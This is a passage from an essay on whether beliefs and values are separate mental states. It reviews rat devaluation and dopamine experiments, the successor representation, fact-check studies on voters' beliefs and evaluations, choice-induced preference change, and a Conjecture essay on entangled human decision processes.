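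Even so, the rats' final values may not have changed. A fully specified outcome includes the state of the animal's body, and a rat could always have been disposed to like salt when it is short of salt and dislike it otherwise. The injections would then have changed the rat's circumstances but not its utilities, much as cold weather makes soup more appealing. The rats had never been short of salt, so they can't have learned this preference from experience, which fits the view that evolution builds in an animal's basic values.

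Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments, including one Dickinson published in 1986. In those experiments, rats that were newly short of salt did not repeat actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted it again while short of it. So a cue can attract an animal as soon as the need arises, but the animal may not take a goal-directed action until it learns how good the outcome now is.

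This complicates the dualist's view. The action seems to depend on a stored record of how good salt is, and like a belief, this record can be out of date until experience corrects it. This also resembles Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that people learn what they value from their own pleasure and disgust.

### Two kinds of prediction error

The rats' behaviour shows what they had learned but not how they learned it. In many theories, prediction errors drive learning as well as perception. Theories of learning distinguish two main types:

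reward prediction error = reward received + further reward now expected − reward expected beforehand

state prediction error = 1 − the probability the learner had given to what happened

After each error, the learner moves the estimate part of the way towards what happened. Suppose someone expects a button to earn 10 cents and it earns 25. The reward prediction error is 15 cents, and if she corrects a fifth of it, she will expect 13 cents next time. Suppose she also thought there was a 50% chance that the button would bring up a picture of a spiral, and it did. The state prediction error is 0.5, and if she corrects a fifth of that too, she will now put the chance at 60%.

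Learning from reward errors alone is called model-free, because the learner stores only how much reward each action tends to bring. Model-based learning uses state errors to build a map of what leads to what, which the learner can then use to plan.

The two errors often occur together in everyday life. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* gives a free doughnut with one's coffee as an example of a reward prediction error, and an unexpectedly closed coffee shop as an example of a state prediction error. But the closed shop is also disappointing, so it should produce both errors.

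Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, separated learning facts from learning values by leaving rewards out at first. They scanned the brains of 20 students and analysed the results from 18. In the first session, the students pressed whichever button was indicated on the screen. Each press brought up one of two pictures, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and a second press led to one of three final pictures. They did this 80 times and earned nothing. During a break, the students learned that the final pictures were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents, and in the second session they chose which buttons to press.

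A purely model-free learner would have learned nothing from the first session and had to guess at the start of the second. On their first free choice, 13 of the 18 students picked the better button. At least that many would do so by luck about 5% of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence by itself. But a model that learned from the exact order of pictures each student had seen predicted later choices better than 99.6% of versions that learned from shuffled orders.

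In the scans, state prediction errors correlated with activity in two areas of the brain's outer layer, the lateral prefrontal cortex and the intraparietal sulcus. Reward prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, deep inside the brain. Students with stronger state-error signals in the right intraparietal sulcus also tended to make better choices early in the second session (r = 0.57).

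The experiment separates learning how events are connected from learning how much reward follows an action, which is closer to instrumental value. This doesn't show that the brain learns facts in one place and values in another, because a reward prediction error corrects an estimate of how many cents a button will bring, and that looks like a factual matter the student could be right or wrong about. The paper *Addiction as a disorder of belief* explains that a burst of firing in dopamine neurons, which are thought to carry these errors, indicates that the world is *better than expected* and doesn't track reward itself. The final values in this experiment were whatever made the students want money. The students already had those values when they arrived, and neither kind of error changed them.

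Gläscher and colleagues describe even these two signals as only partly distinct, and a mixture of the two strategies best fitted the choices of the students in their study. Planning's weight in that mixture fell from nearly 60% on the first free choice to about 25% by the tenth.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a task that can distinguish the strategies on every trial. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains the logic of such tasks. Suppose the left button usually leads to a blue screen and the right button usually leads to a red one. Someone presses left, gets the red screen by a rare accident, and wins money there. A model-free learner presses left again, because pressing left was followed by a win. A planner switches to the right button, because it usually leads to the red screen. People's choices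 showed both tendencies. Signals in the ventral striatum, the region most closely associated with reward errors, also showed both, in proportions that matched the choices. Daw and colleagues had expected these signals to reflect only model-free learning, but the region also uses knowledge of how the task works.

### The successor representation

There is also a strategy between planning and simple reward learning. A learner can store how often each situation leads to every later situation, and keep the rewards in a separate list. This store is called the successor representation. The value of a situation s is then

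V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′), summed over all situations s′

M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the learner expects after starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward there. (Later visits usually count for less, but we can ignore that here.)

In a hypothetical castle game, the left door leads to the north hall and then to a gold chest containing £10. The right door leads to the south hall and then to a silver chest containing £1. The left door's M is 1 for the gold chest and 0 for the silver one, so the door's value is 1 × £10 + 0 × £1 = £10.

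The player now discovers a change by starting from the halls, without going back through the doors. If the two chests have swapped contents, she updates R, and the left door's value becomes 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = £1, which is correct. If the halls have swapped exits instead, so that the north hall now leads to the silver chest, she updates the entries for the halls. But her entry for the left door still has 1 for the gold chest, and she can correct it only by going through that door again.

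| Value of the left door | Correct | Model-free learner | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| After the chests swap contents | £1 | £10 | £1 | £1 |
| After the halls swap exits | £1 | £10 | £10 | £1 |

In a test of this kind, 58 people each played 20 games. They changed their preference between starting points most when the rewards had swapped. They changed it less when the transitions had swapped, but still clearly more than in control games where nothing had changed. They also took longest to answer after the transitions had swapped. Neither planning nor model-free learning predicts a difference between the two kinds of change, and the successor representation alone predicts no adjustment when transitions change. The researchers concluded that people combine the successor representation with some planning.

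Alternatively, people might be planners who learn new rewards faster than new transitions. After three observations, a planner who corrected 90% of each error about rewards but only 30% of each error about transitions would have adjusted 99.9% of the way to new rewards but only 66% of the way to new transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which gave a similar task to 130 low-risk drinkers, simulated a planner with these learning rates as one alternative to the successor representation. But in the experiment with 58 people, participants mastered the new transitions as quickly as the new rewards, which counts against this explanation.

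The difference between the two kinds of change suggests that people store facts in a condensed form that is hard to update when only a middle part changes. It doesn't show that people learn facts badly and values well.

The condensed form can also reflect the learner's old values, though it otherwise works like a belief about the world. Suppose the north hall always had a second exit, to an iron chest that used to be empty, so the player never took it. Her entry for the left door therefore has 0 for the iron chest. If she later starts from the north hall and finds £20 in that chest, her stored figures for the left door still leave it out. Only a reward has changed, but she misjudges the left door because her record of where it leads depends on where she used to want to go. Experimenters call this kind of change policy revaluation, and the study of drinkers included it.

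### Dopamine and neutral news

The best-known evidence for a separate value-learning signal comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. In the 1990s, researchers recorded these neurons in macaques and found that most fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and at their usual rate when a fully expected reward came. A reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, should follow the same pattern. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* puts the share of recorded neurons that responded this way at 55 to 80%.

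If that were all dopamine did, a burst of it should make whatever came before seem more valuable, without teaching the animal any other facts. Researchers tested this in rats in 2017, using sounds and lights that had no connection with food. The rats first learned that cue A comes before cue X. Then the researchers presented A together with a new cue, C, again followed by X. Rats normally learn little about C here, because A already predicts X, leaving no prediction error to learn from.

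In 18 of the rats, the experimenters used laser light to switch on the dopamine neurons just as X began, which created an artificial error. Another 19 control rats received the same light, but their neurons weren't sensitive to it. All the rats then learned that X comes before sugar pellets. When C came on by itself, the rats with the artificial error looked in the food cup more often than the control rats. C had never come before food, so the rats with the artificial error had apparently learned that C leads to X.

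To check whether the burst had instead made C seem good in some general way, the experimenters gave ten of these rats the devaluation test. Five ate pellets just before an injection that made them sick. The other five got their pellets about six hours after the injection, so they had no reason to link the pellets to the sickness. The first five then looked in the cup less when C came on. A general value attached to C shouldn't have fallen just because pellets had become disgusting. In a second experiment, switching the dopamine neurons off between two neutral cues weakened the rats' learning that one led to the other.

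These manipulations were artificial, because the laser kept the neurons active for longer than a natural burst usually lasts and chance partly determined which neurons it reached. But later work supports the same conclusion. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of these neurons carry information about *what* was unexpected. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) concluded that brief bursts of dopamine don't work as the classic theory requires.

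Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured natural dopamine release while rats learned first about neutral cues and then about rewards. Release tracked prediction errors about both neutral cues and rewards in the two brain regions they recorded. One of these regions, the nucleus accumbens, is part of the ventral striatum, where Gläscher and colleagues had found reward errors but no sign of state errors. The two results needn't conflict, since brain scans measure blood oxygen, not dopamine, and a study of 18 people could easily miss a weak signal. But given the dopamine results, the scans are poor evidence that the ventral striatum doesn't signal errors about neutral facts.

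Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2017), in *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error*, propose that dopamine signals errors in all kinds of predictions, including predictions of reward. On their theory, it supports learning that falls between model-based and model-free, such as learning a successor representation. Dopamine may also help change which situations an animal distinguishes. When a cue suddenly stops bringing food, animals don't unlearn the old connection, and may respond to the cue again later or in another place. According to *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, one explanation is that large, persistent errors lead the animal to treat the present as a new situation with its own rules.

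### From learning signals to kinds of state

Counting the signals that drive learning can't tell us whether beliefs and values are separate kinds of state. Even if animals learn about both neutral events and rewards through dopamine, that one signal could train two kinds of state. Two separate signals could also train a single kind. People learn some facts by looking and others by listening, which involve different parts of the brain, but they form beliefs either way.

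How a state behaves after learning is better evidence of whether beliefs and values are separate than the learning process itself. Devaluation experiments and the salt-lever experiment both show that the value of an outcome can change while the animal's expectations about how to get it, or what comes before it, stay the same. Those results would hold even if the same neurons produced every prediction error in the brain.

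Gregory could still say that a person's desire for salt is a belief that she has reason to eat some. The salt lever experiment is a small problem for this view, because an injection isn't evidence about reasons. He might answer that a shortage gives a person a reason to eat salt and that a craving makes her aware of that reason. He also doesn't have to explain the rats, since he denies that other animals have desires like ours.

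### Where habits belong

A rat that presses a lever for pellets it won't eat doesn't seem to be acting on a desire for pellets. According to a common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. On that theory, the state that makes the rat press isn't a desire for any outcome, because the pressing doesn't depend on what the rat expects it to achieve. The state isn't obviously a belief either, because the rat has learned that the pellets are bad and presses anyway.

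Model-free learning offers one explanation. Suppose a walker has hiked every weekend for years, with a 20% chance of rain, and has stored only the result, that hiking is worth 8. When a forecast raises the chance of rain to 60%, the stored 8 stays the same, because it contains no separate figure for rain. It also wouldn't change straight away if the walker stopped enjoying dry hikes. The 8 came from a credence of 0.8 that the hike would be dry and a utility of 10 for a dry hike, but a certainty of something worth 8 would have produced the same number, so nobody could recover the separate belief and value from it.

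In this respect habits resemble the hen's food call, which Millikan describes as both a report and an instruction. But she thinks such signals came before beliefs and desires, whereas a habit often develops out of them. The rat now presses automatically, but it used to press because it wanted pellets and expected to get them.

The answer to the dispute about the dog may therefore change over time. Soon after the first jabs, the dog might bark again as soon as it found the poker cold, and in that case it would have learned a fact and kept its values. After years of silence, it might stay quiet even beside a cold poker, and it might no longer have a separate belief or value that explains why.

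## Do people's values move when their factual beliefs are corrected?

In the devaluation test, an experimenter changes how much a rat values a pellet without changing what the rat knows about the lever. Political scientists have often run the reverse test on people, correcting a factual belief and checking whether an evaluation changes too.

A dualist expects a factual correction to change someone's evaluation only if the fact bears on something they already care about. A voter who supports a candidate for promising to cut taxes, for example, should care little that he got a crime figure wrong. But if every belief update shifts a person's values, her evaluation should change at least slightly even when the fact is irrelevant to her goals. A large change after a relevant correction is therefore compatible with dualism, because it may only be a change in instrumental value. Finding no change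 after an irrelevant correction refutes the opposing view only if the experiment could have detected a very small shift.

### Correcting a candidate's supporters

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two experiments from the 2016 US presidential campaign. In one, people read an article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime. Some versions included a fact-check with official figures that showed a long decline. Among Trump's supporters in a sample of 1,203 people, the average belief about crime fell from 4.17 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean a greater increase in crime. Their rating of Trump, also out of five, fell by 0.10, which is less than its standard error of 0.14. In a second sample of 2,983 people, the rating fell by 0.21, with a standard error of 0.13.

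These results rule out a large drop in support but not a modest one. In the first sample, the true drop could have been as large as 0.37.

The other experiment took place on the night of a presidential debate. Trump had said that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and a fact-check made his supporters' beliefs about unemployment there more accurate. Five days later, they were a little less inclined to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to say they would vote for him. We would expect this if his accuracy affected how they judged his performance but wasn't why they supported him.

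### Immigration figures

Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country, and people with higher estimates tend to be more hostile to immigration. If the estimates caused the hostility, correcting them should reduce it. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin tested this in seven survey experiments over 11 years, reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019). They typically told some respondents that about 12 in 100 people in the United States were born abroad. In one experiment, according to Sides on the political science site Good Authority, estimates dropped by 6 points among people who saw the figure and by 11 points among those who guessed before seeing it.

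People's attitudes to immigration didn't change in line with their corrected beliefs. A 2016 draft by Hopkins and colleagues covers four of the surveys and reports results on a five-point scale, where 5 means wanting far less immigration. Hearing the correct figure moved people 0.24 points towards restriction in 2006 and 0.29 points away from it in 2008. In two surveys from 2010 combined, the shift was 0.10 points towards restriction, with a standard error of 0.07. Because the effects kept changing direction, they look more like chance than a small, steady influence of beliefs on values.

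Later work is mixed. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, again found little change in attitudes after correcting Americans' beliefs about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare. But *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites recent experiments in which facts changed policy attitudes and preferences between candidates.

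Part of the explanation may be that some facts matter more to people than others. *Identity and inequality misperceptions, demographic determinants and efficacy of corrective measures* describes an experiment with more than 5,000 German university students. Information about refugees' education changed how much the students worried about competition for jobs, but not their general attitude to refugees. The paper also describes a study in which people tended to want more redistribution after learning that they ranked lower in the income distribution than they had thought. A dualist would expect both results, because refugees' qualifications directly affect who competes for which jobs, and someone who wants more money has a new reason to favour redistribution once she learns that she is relatively poor.

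### When correct facts help the other side

*Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (Barrera, Guriev and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 2,480 French voters before the 2017 presidential election. One group read misleading claims that the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen had made about immigration, a second read the claims followed by official figures, a third read only the figures, and a fourth read nothing.

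The official figures made people's beliefs more accurate. But support for Le Pen was about 5 percentage points higher among people who read her claims than among people who read nothing, whether or not they then read the figures. Among people who read only the figures, support was 3 points higher, which could easily be chance. Even the 5-point differences are statistically significant only after adjusting for how people had voted before.

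Barrera and colleagues think that any information about immigration, true or false, made the issue more *salient*, so that voters gave it more weight. Suppose a voter scores two candidates out of 10 on immigration and on the economy:

| | Immigration | Economy | Total if immigration counts for 40% | Total if immigration counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A, before the correction | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
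| Candidate A, after the correction | 7 | 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Candidate B | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The voter at first gives immigration a weight of 40% and prefers B. The correction lowers her opinion of A's immigration policy, but reading about immigration also raises its weight to 60%, and she ends up preferring A.

If the weights measure how much she cares about each issue for its own sake, the correction has changed her values, though not through the content of the news. But the weights may have changed only because immigration is on her mind, as the needle was on Howard's mind when he refused his injections. In that case the old weights should return once she stops thinking about it. Barrera and colleagues asked people how they intended to vote straight after they had read the texts, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

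### How small a shift could anyone detect?

The most sensitive of these tests comes from the 2020 US election. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, tested fact-checks of 21 pieces of misinformation on 17,681 people. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by an average of 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, and about two thirds of this effect remained a week later. Feelings towards the people and groups in the stories changed by less than half a point out of 100, in the expected direction. For instance, debunking a story that falsely accused the judge Amy Coney Barrett of making homophobic remarks should make people feel slightly warmer towards her.

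These facts were relevant, so both sides would predict some change. Testing the claim that *every* update shifts values requires irrelevant facts, which might produce even smaller shifts. If ratings on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, an experimenter would need about 226,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference, and 1.4 million per group for a tenth of a point. If she also measured everyone's attitude beforehand, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the later ones, she would need about 43,000 people per group for the quarter-point difference.

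The control group in the crime experiment read an article about birdwatching and presumably learned something from it. If every change in belief shifts values, then their values shifted too, and the experiment could show only that one piece of information had a different effect from another.

An experimenter also can't just watch one person closely, because people's answers vary for no apparent reason. In the surveys behind *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people judged the same moral dilemmas several times. Those who changed their answer between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again in the third, and few of the changes came from people who said they had thought further or talked to someone. This variation would hide a tiny effect of learning the capital of Peru.

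The claim that every belief update has *some* effect on values is therefore almost impossible to refute, unless its defenders say how large the effect is. The experiments count against the stronger claim that correcting a belief typically changes related evaluations noticeably. They provide less evidence about final values, because nobody measured those. People probably support a candidate or a level of immigration largely because of the consequences they expect.

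### How far a change of attitude spreads

Some psychologists think of a person's attitudes as a network, in which changing one tends to change those connected to it. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, looked for this effect in three samples, one made up of political staffers, journalists and other professionals. Participants read a newspaper opinion piece that criticised government involvement in one area, such as the railways or veterans' health care. On average, the piece moved their views on that area by 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the sample, and their views on the other areas by 0.02 or less. According to the *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)*, the pooled spillover was −1.7% of the direct effect, with a confidence interval from −8% to 6%, so a spillover of a few per cent is still possible.

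Coppock and Green also repeated an earlier experiment that bears more directly on facts and values. Two graphs showed the same data on income inequality, but one had a stretched scale that made the rise look dramatic. People who saw the stretched graph were about 25 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had risen. Their belief that the economic system is fair fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original study and 0.07 in the repeat, and neither fall was statistically significant. Pooling the two gives a fall of about 0.11, give or take 0.11, which is weak evidence of a small effect. A dualist could accept such an effect, since someone who already disliked inequality would have a reason to think the system less fair.

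People may fail to adjust related views because they don't think of the connection. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* describes an experiment that tested this on 2,414 people. Some of them learned about inequality and then read that experts link it to social mobility, the chance of moving up or down the economic ladder. They updated their beliefs about inequality, but their beliefs about mobility did not clearly change, and the exploratory results gave no evidence that their economic preferences had changed.

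Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, did find that change spreads from one attitude to others. In two experiments with about 3,000 people each, they mapped which attitudes went together, then changed people's attitude to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes changed too, typically more if they were closer to the target on the map. The two sets of findings are compatible if influence fades quickly with distance, since opinions on railways and on veterans' health care may be far apart for most people. But such quick fading would count against the idea that each update noticeably affects all of a person's values.

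One network model puts moral beliefs and beliefs about other people in a single system. Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs to explain belief change*, give each belief a value b between −1 (complete disagreement) and 1 (complete agreement). The dissonance of belief i is

H_i = Σ ω_ij × |b_i − b_j|, summed over all other beliefs j

where ω_ij is the strength of the tie between beliefs i and j. Suppose a parent rates "vaccines are good for children" at −0.5 and "most doctors think vaccines are safe" at 0.8, and the tie has strength 0.3. This pair contributes 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 to the dissonance. Raising the first belief to 0.4 would cut that to 0.12, but so would lowering the second to −0.1. The model doesn't favour changing either the moral or the social belief.

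Dalege and van der Does surveyed 979 people three times about vaccines and genetically modified food. As the model predicts, people with more dissonance were more likely to change their beliefs later. The formula treats every belief alike, but this is little evidence that beliefs and values are one kind of state, because almost any connected quantities could be put into such a network. The "moral" items also included partly factual claims, such as whether vaccines benefit children. The data showed two distinct but connected clusters, one moral and one social, so even within this model, beliefs that influence each other can form separate groups.

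### Good news and bad news

Values also influence beliefs. In 2011, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of suffering misfortunes such as cancer, told them the average risk, and then asked again. People moved their estimates further towards the average when it was lower than they had guessed than when it was higher. For example, someone who had said 40% and was told 30% might drop almost to 30%, while someone who had said 10% and was told the same might rise by only a few points.

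Punit Shah and colleagues objected that an unbiased learner could produce the same pattern. Suppose a non-smoker thinks her risk of a disease is 10% and the average risk is 40%. If she hears that the average is 30%, the experimenters count this as bad news, because 30% is higher than 10%. But the disease is less common than she thought, so for her this is good news, and she would be right to lower her estimate. In reply, Neil Garrett and Sharot asked people what they thought the average was, classed the news as good or bad by comparing it with that guess, and still found that people learned more from good news. Researchers still dispute whether the bias exists and how large it is.

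Hopkins and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with immigration. People may dislike immigration for other reasons and then give a high estimate of the number of immigrants because it fits their attitude. That would explain why estimates and attitudes are correlated, and why correcting the estimates changes attitudes so little.

A bias of this kind would count against a dualist who thinks that real people revise their beliefs independently of what they want. It wouldn't show that wishes are beliefs, and neither does the case of the politician who resists evidence against her party's policy.

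### Liking what one has chosen

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down, which suggests that choosing something makes people like it more. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) stresses that Keith Chen and Jane Risen found a serious flaw in the method.

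Chen and Risen point out that a choice also reveals what people already liked. Suppose a woman's true liking is 7 out of 10 for a holiday in Greece and 5 for one in Portugal, but ratings are imprecise and she happens to give both a 6. When she has to choose, she will probably pick Greece. Her second ratings will on average be closer to 7 and 5, so the gap seems to grow from 0 to 2 even though her preferences haven't changed.

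One remedy is to have a second group rate everything twice before choosing. Their ratings are just as imprecise, but the choice can't have caused any difference between them. If the gap between the chosen and rejected options grows more in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second, choosing caused the extra growth. Another remedy is to make the choice blind. Sharot and colleagues told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to read, but showed them only meaningless symbols. People picked one and then learned which destination they had supposedly chosen. They rated it more highly afterwards, but not when a computer had made the choice. In a 2021 review of studies that avoid the flaw, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman concluded that choosing does change preferences.

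This is some of the best evidence that an irrelevant belief can alter an evaluation, because "I picked Greece" contains no information about Greece. But a person may take it as evidence of what she likes. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people learn their own preferences by observing what they do. In one experiment, people tasted jams and chose a favourite. The experimenters then secretly switched the jars, and people explained why they had preferred the jam they had actually rejected. The people choosing holidays may likewise have thought that they had picked Greece because they liked it. If so, they changed a belief about their values, as Leila did about the cello, and their liking for Greece may have changed later or not at all.

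### Rokeach's enduring beliefs

*The Nature of Human Values* (1973), by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, shaped how researchers measure values. It defines a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting or one state of existence is preferable to its opposite. By this definition, every change in a person's values is a change in their beliefs.

However, defining values as beliefs can't settle whether the two are separate kinds of mental state. Rokeach divided beliefs into those that can be true or false, those that judge something good or bad, and those that prescribe what to do or aim for. He put values in the last group. Someone who thinks beliefs and values are separate kinds of state could accept all three groups and say that Rokeach used "belief" for both kinds. His definition also leaves open whether prescriptive beliefs respond to evidence as other beliefs do, and whether correcting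 a factual belief changes them.

Rokeach tested something close to this. He asked students to rank 18 values and then told them that students like them had put freedom first and equality well down the list. He suggested that this ranking meant they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Months later, these students ranked equality higher than a control group did, and more of them responded to an invitation to join a civil rights organisation.

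This effect lasted longer than those of most corrections of immigration figures, perhaps because Rokeach's information was about the students' own values. It also criticised them, so they may have wanted to look better, to themselves or to him. Coppock and Green found a weaker effect of the same sort. People who favoured smaller government wanted slightly less public spending when prompted to be consistent, by about 0.17 scale points in one sample and 0.15 in another. Both results suggest that people revise some of their values when they notice a conflict among them, as the diner might when she notices that her preferences among restaurants form a cycle.

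### Are human decisions well factored?

The essay *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, argues that people's beliefs, values and decision rules are entangled and don't exist independently. Engineers call a system well factored if it divides into parts that can be understood and changed separately. On the traditional picture, people have such parts: a model of the world, a set of values, and a rule for choosing actions based on both. But people often reject evidence because it threatens their politics. Defenders of the traditional picture treat each such bias as noise added to a rational system, while the essay argues that there are so many biases that entanglement is a simpler explanation.

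In the essay's main example, someone has an idea for a software tool, and a colleague asks him who would use it and whether building it is the best use of his time. He finds these questions hard to answer fairly because the idea is his own and he likes it. With effort, he can separate what he believes about the tool from how he feels about it, but only for this one decision.

A reader of *Human decision processes are not well factored* added a reason to expect this of any agent with limited resources. Such an agent can't check every possible model of the world against the evidence, so it has to use shortcuts. What it wants affects which shortcuts it takes, so it can't update its beliefs independently of what it wants.

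The dualist can reply that two systems can interact and still be separate, just as temperature and pressure are different properties of a gas even when they always rise together. Another reader argued similarly that even if feelings affect what a person perceives, we can still describe the mind as having separate parts, as long as we include the connections between them.

This reply is enough to defend dualism about kinds of state, but it doesn't fully answer the essay, which is mostly about the parts question. If the connections were dense enough, nobody could predict what either part would do without describing the whole system, and dividing it into parts would explain little. The fact-check experiments suggest that the connections aren't that dense, at least in some cases. Trump's supporters revised their beliefs about crime by nearly one point on a five-point scale, while their opinion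 of him barely changed.

The same experiment also shows how values might interfere with beliefs. Trump's supporters rated the accuracy of federal crime statistics at 2.7 out of 4 when the article included the fact-check, compared with 3.0 when it didn't. They largely accepted the figures but trusted the source less, which may make them less willing to accept the next correction. But such distrust can be reasonable. Another reader of Conjecture's essay pointed out that people get most of their beliefs about distant matters from others, so believing whatever an opponent tells them would be dangerous. Even an agent with entirely separate beliefs and values would have reason to be wary of information from someone who wants it to fail.
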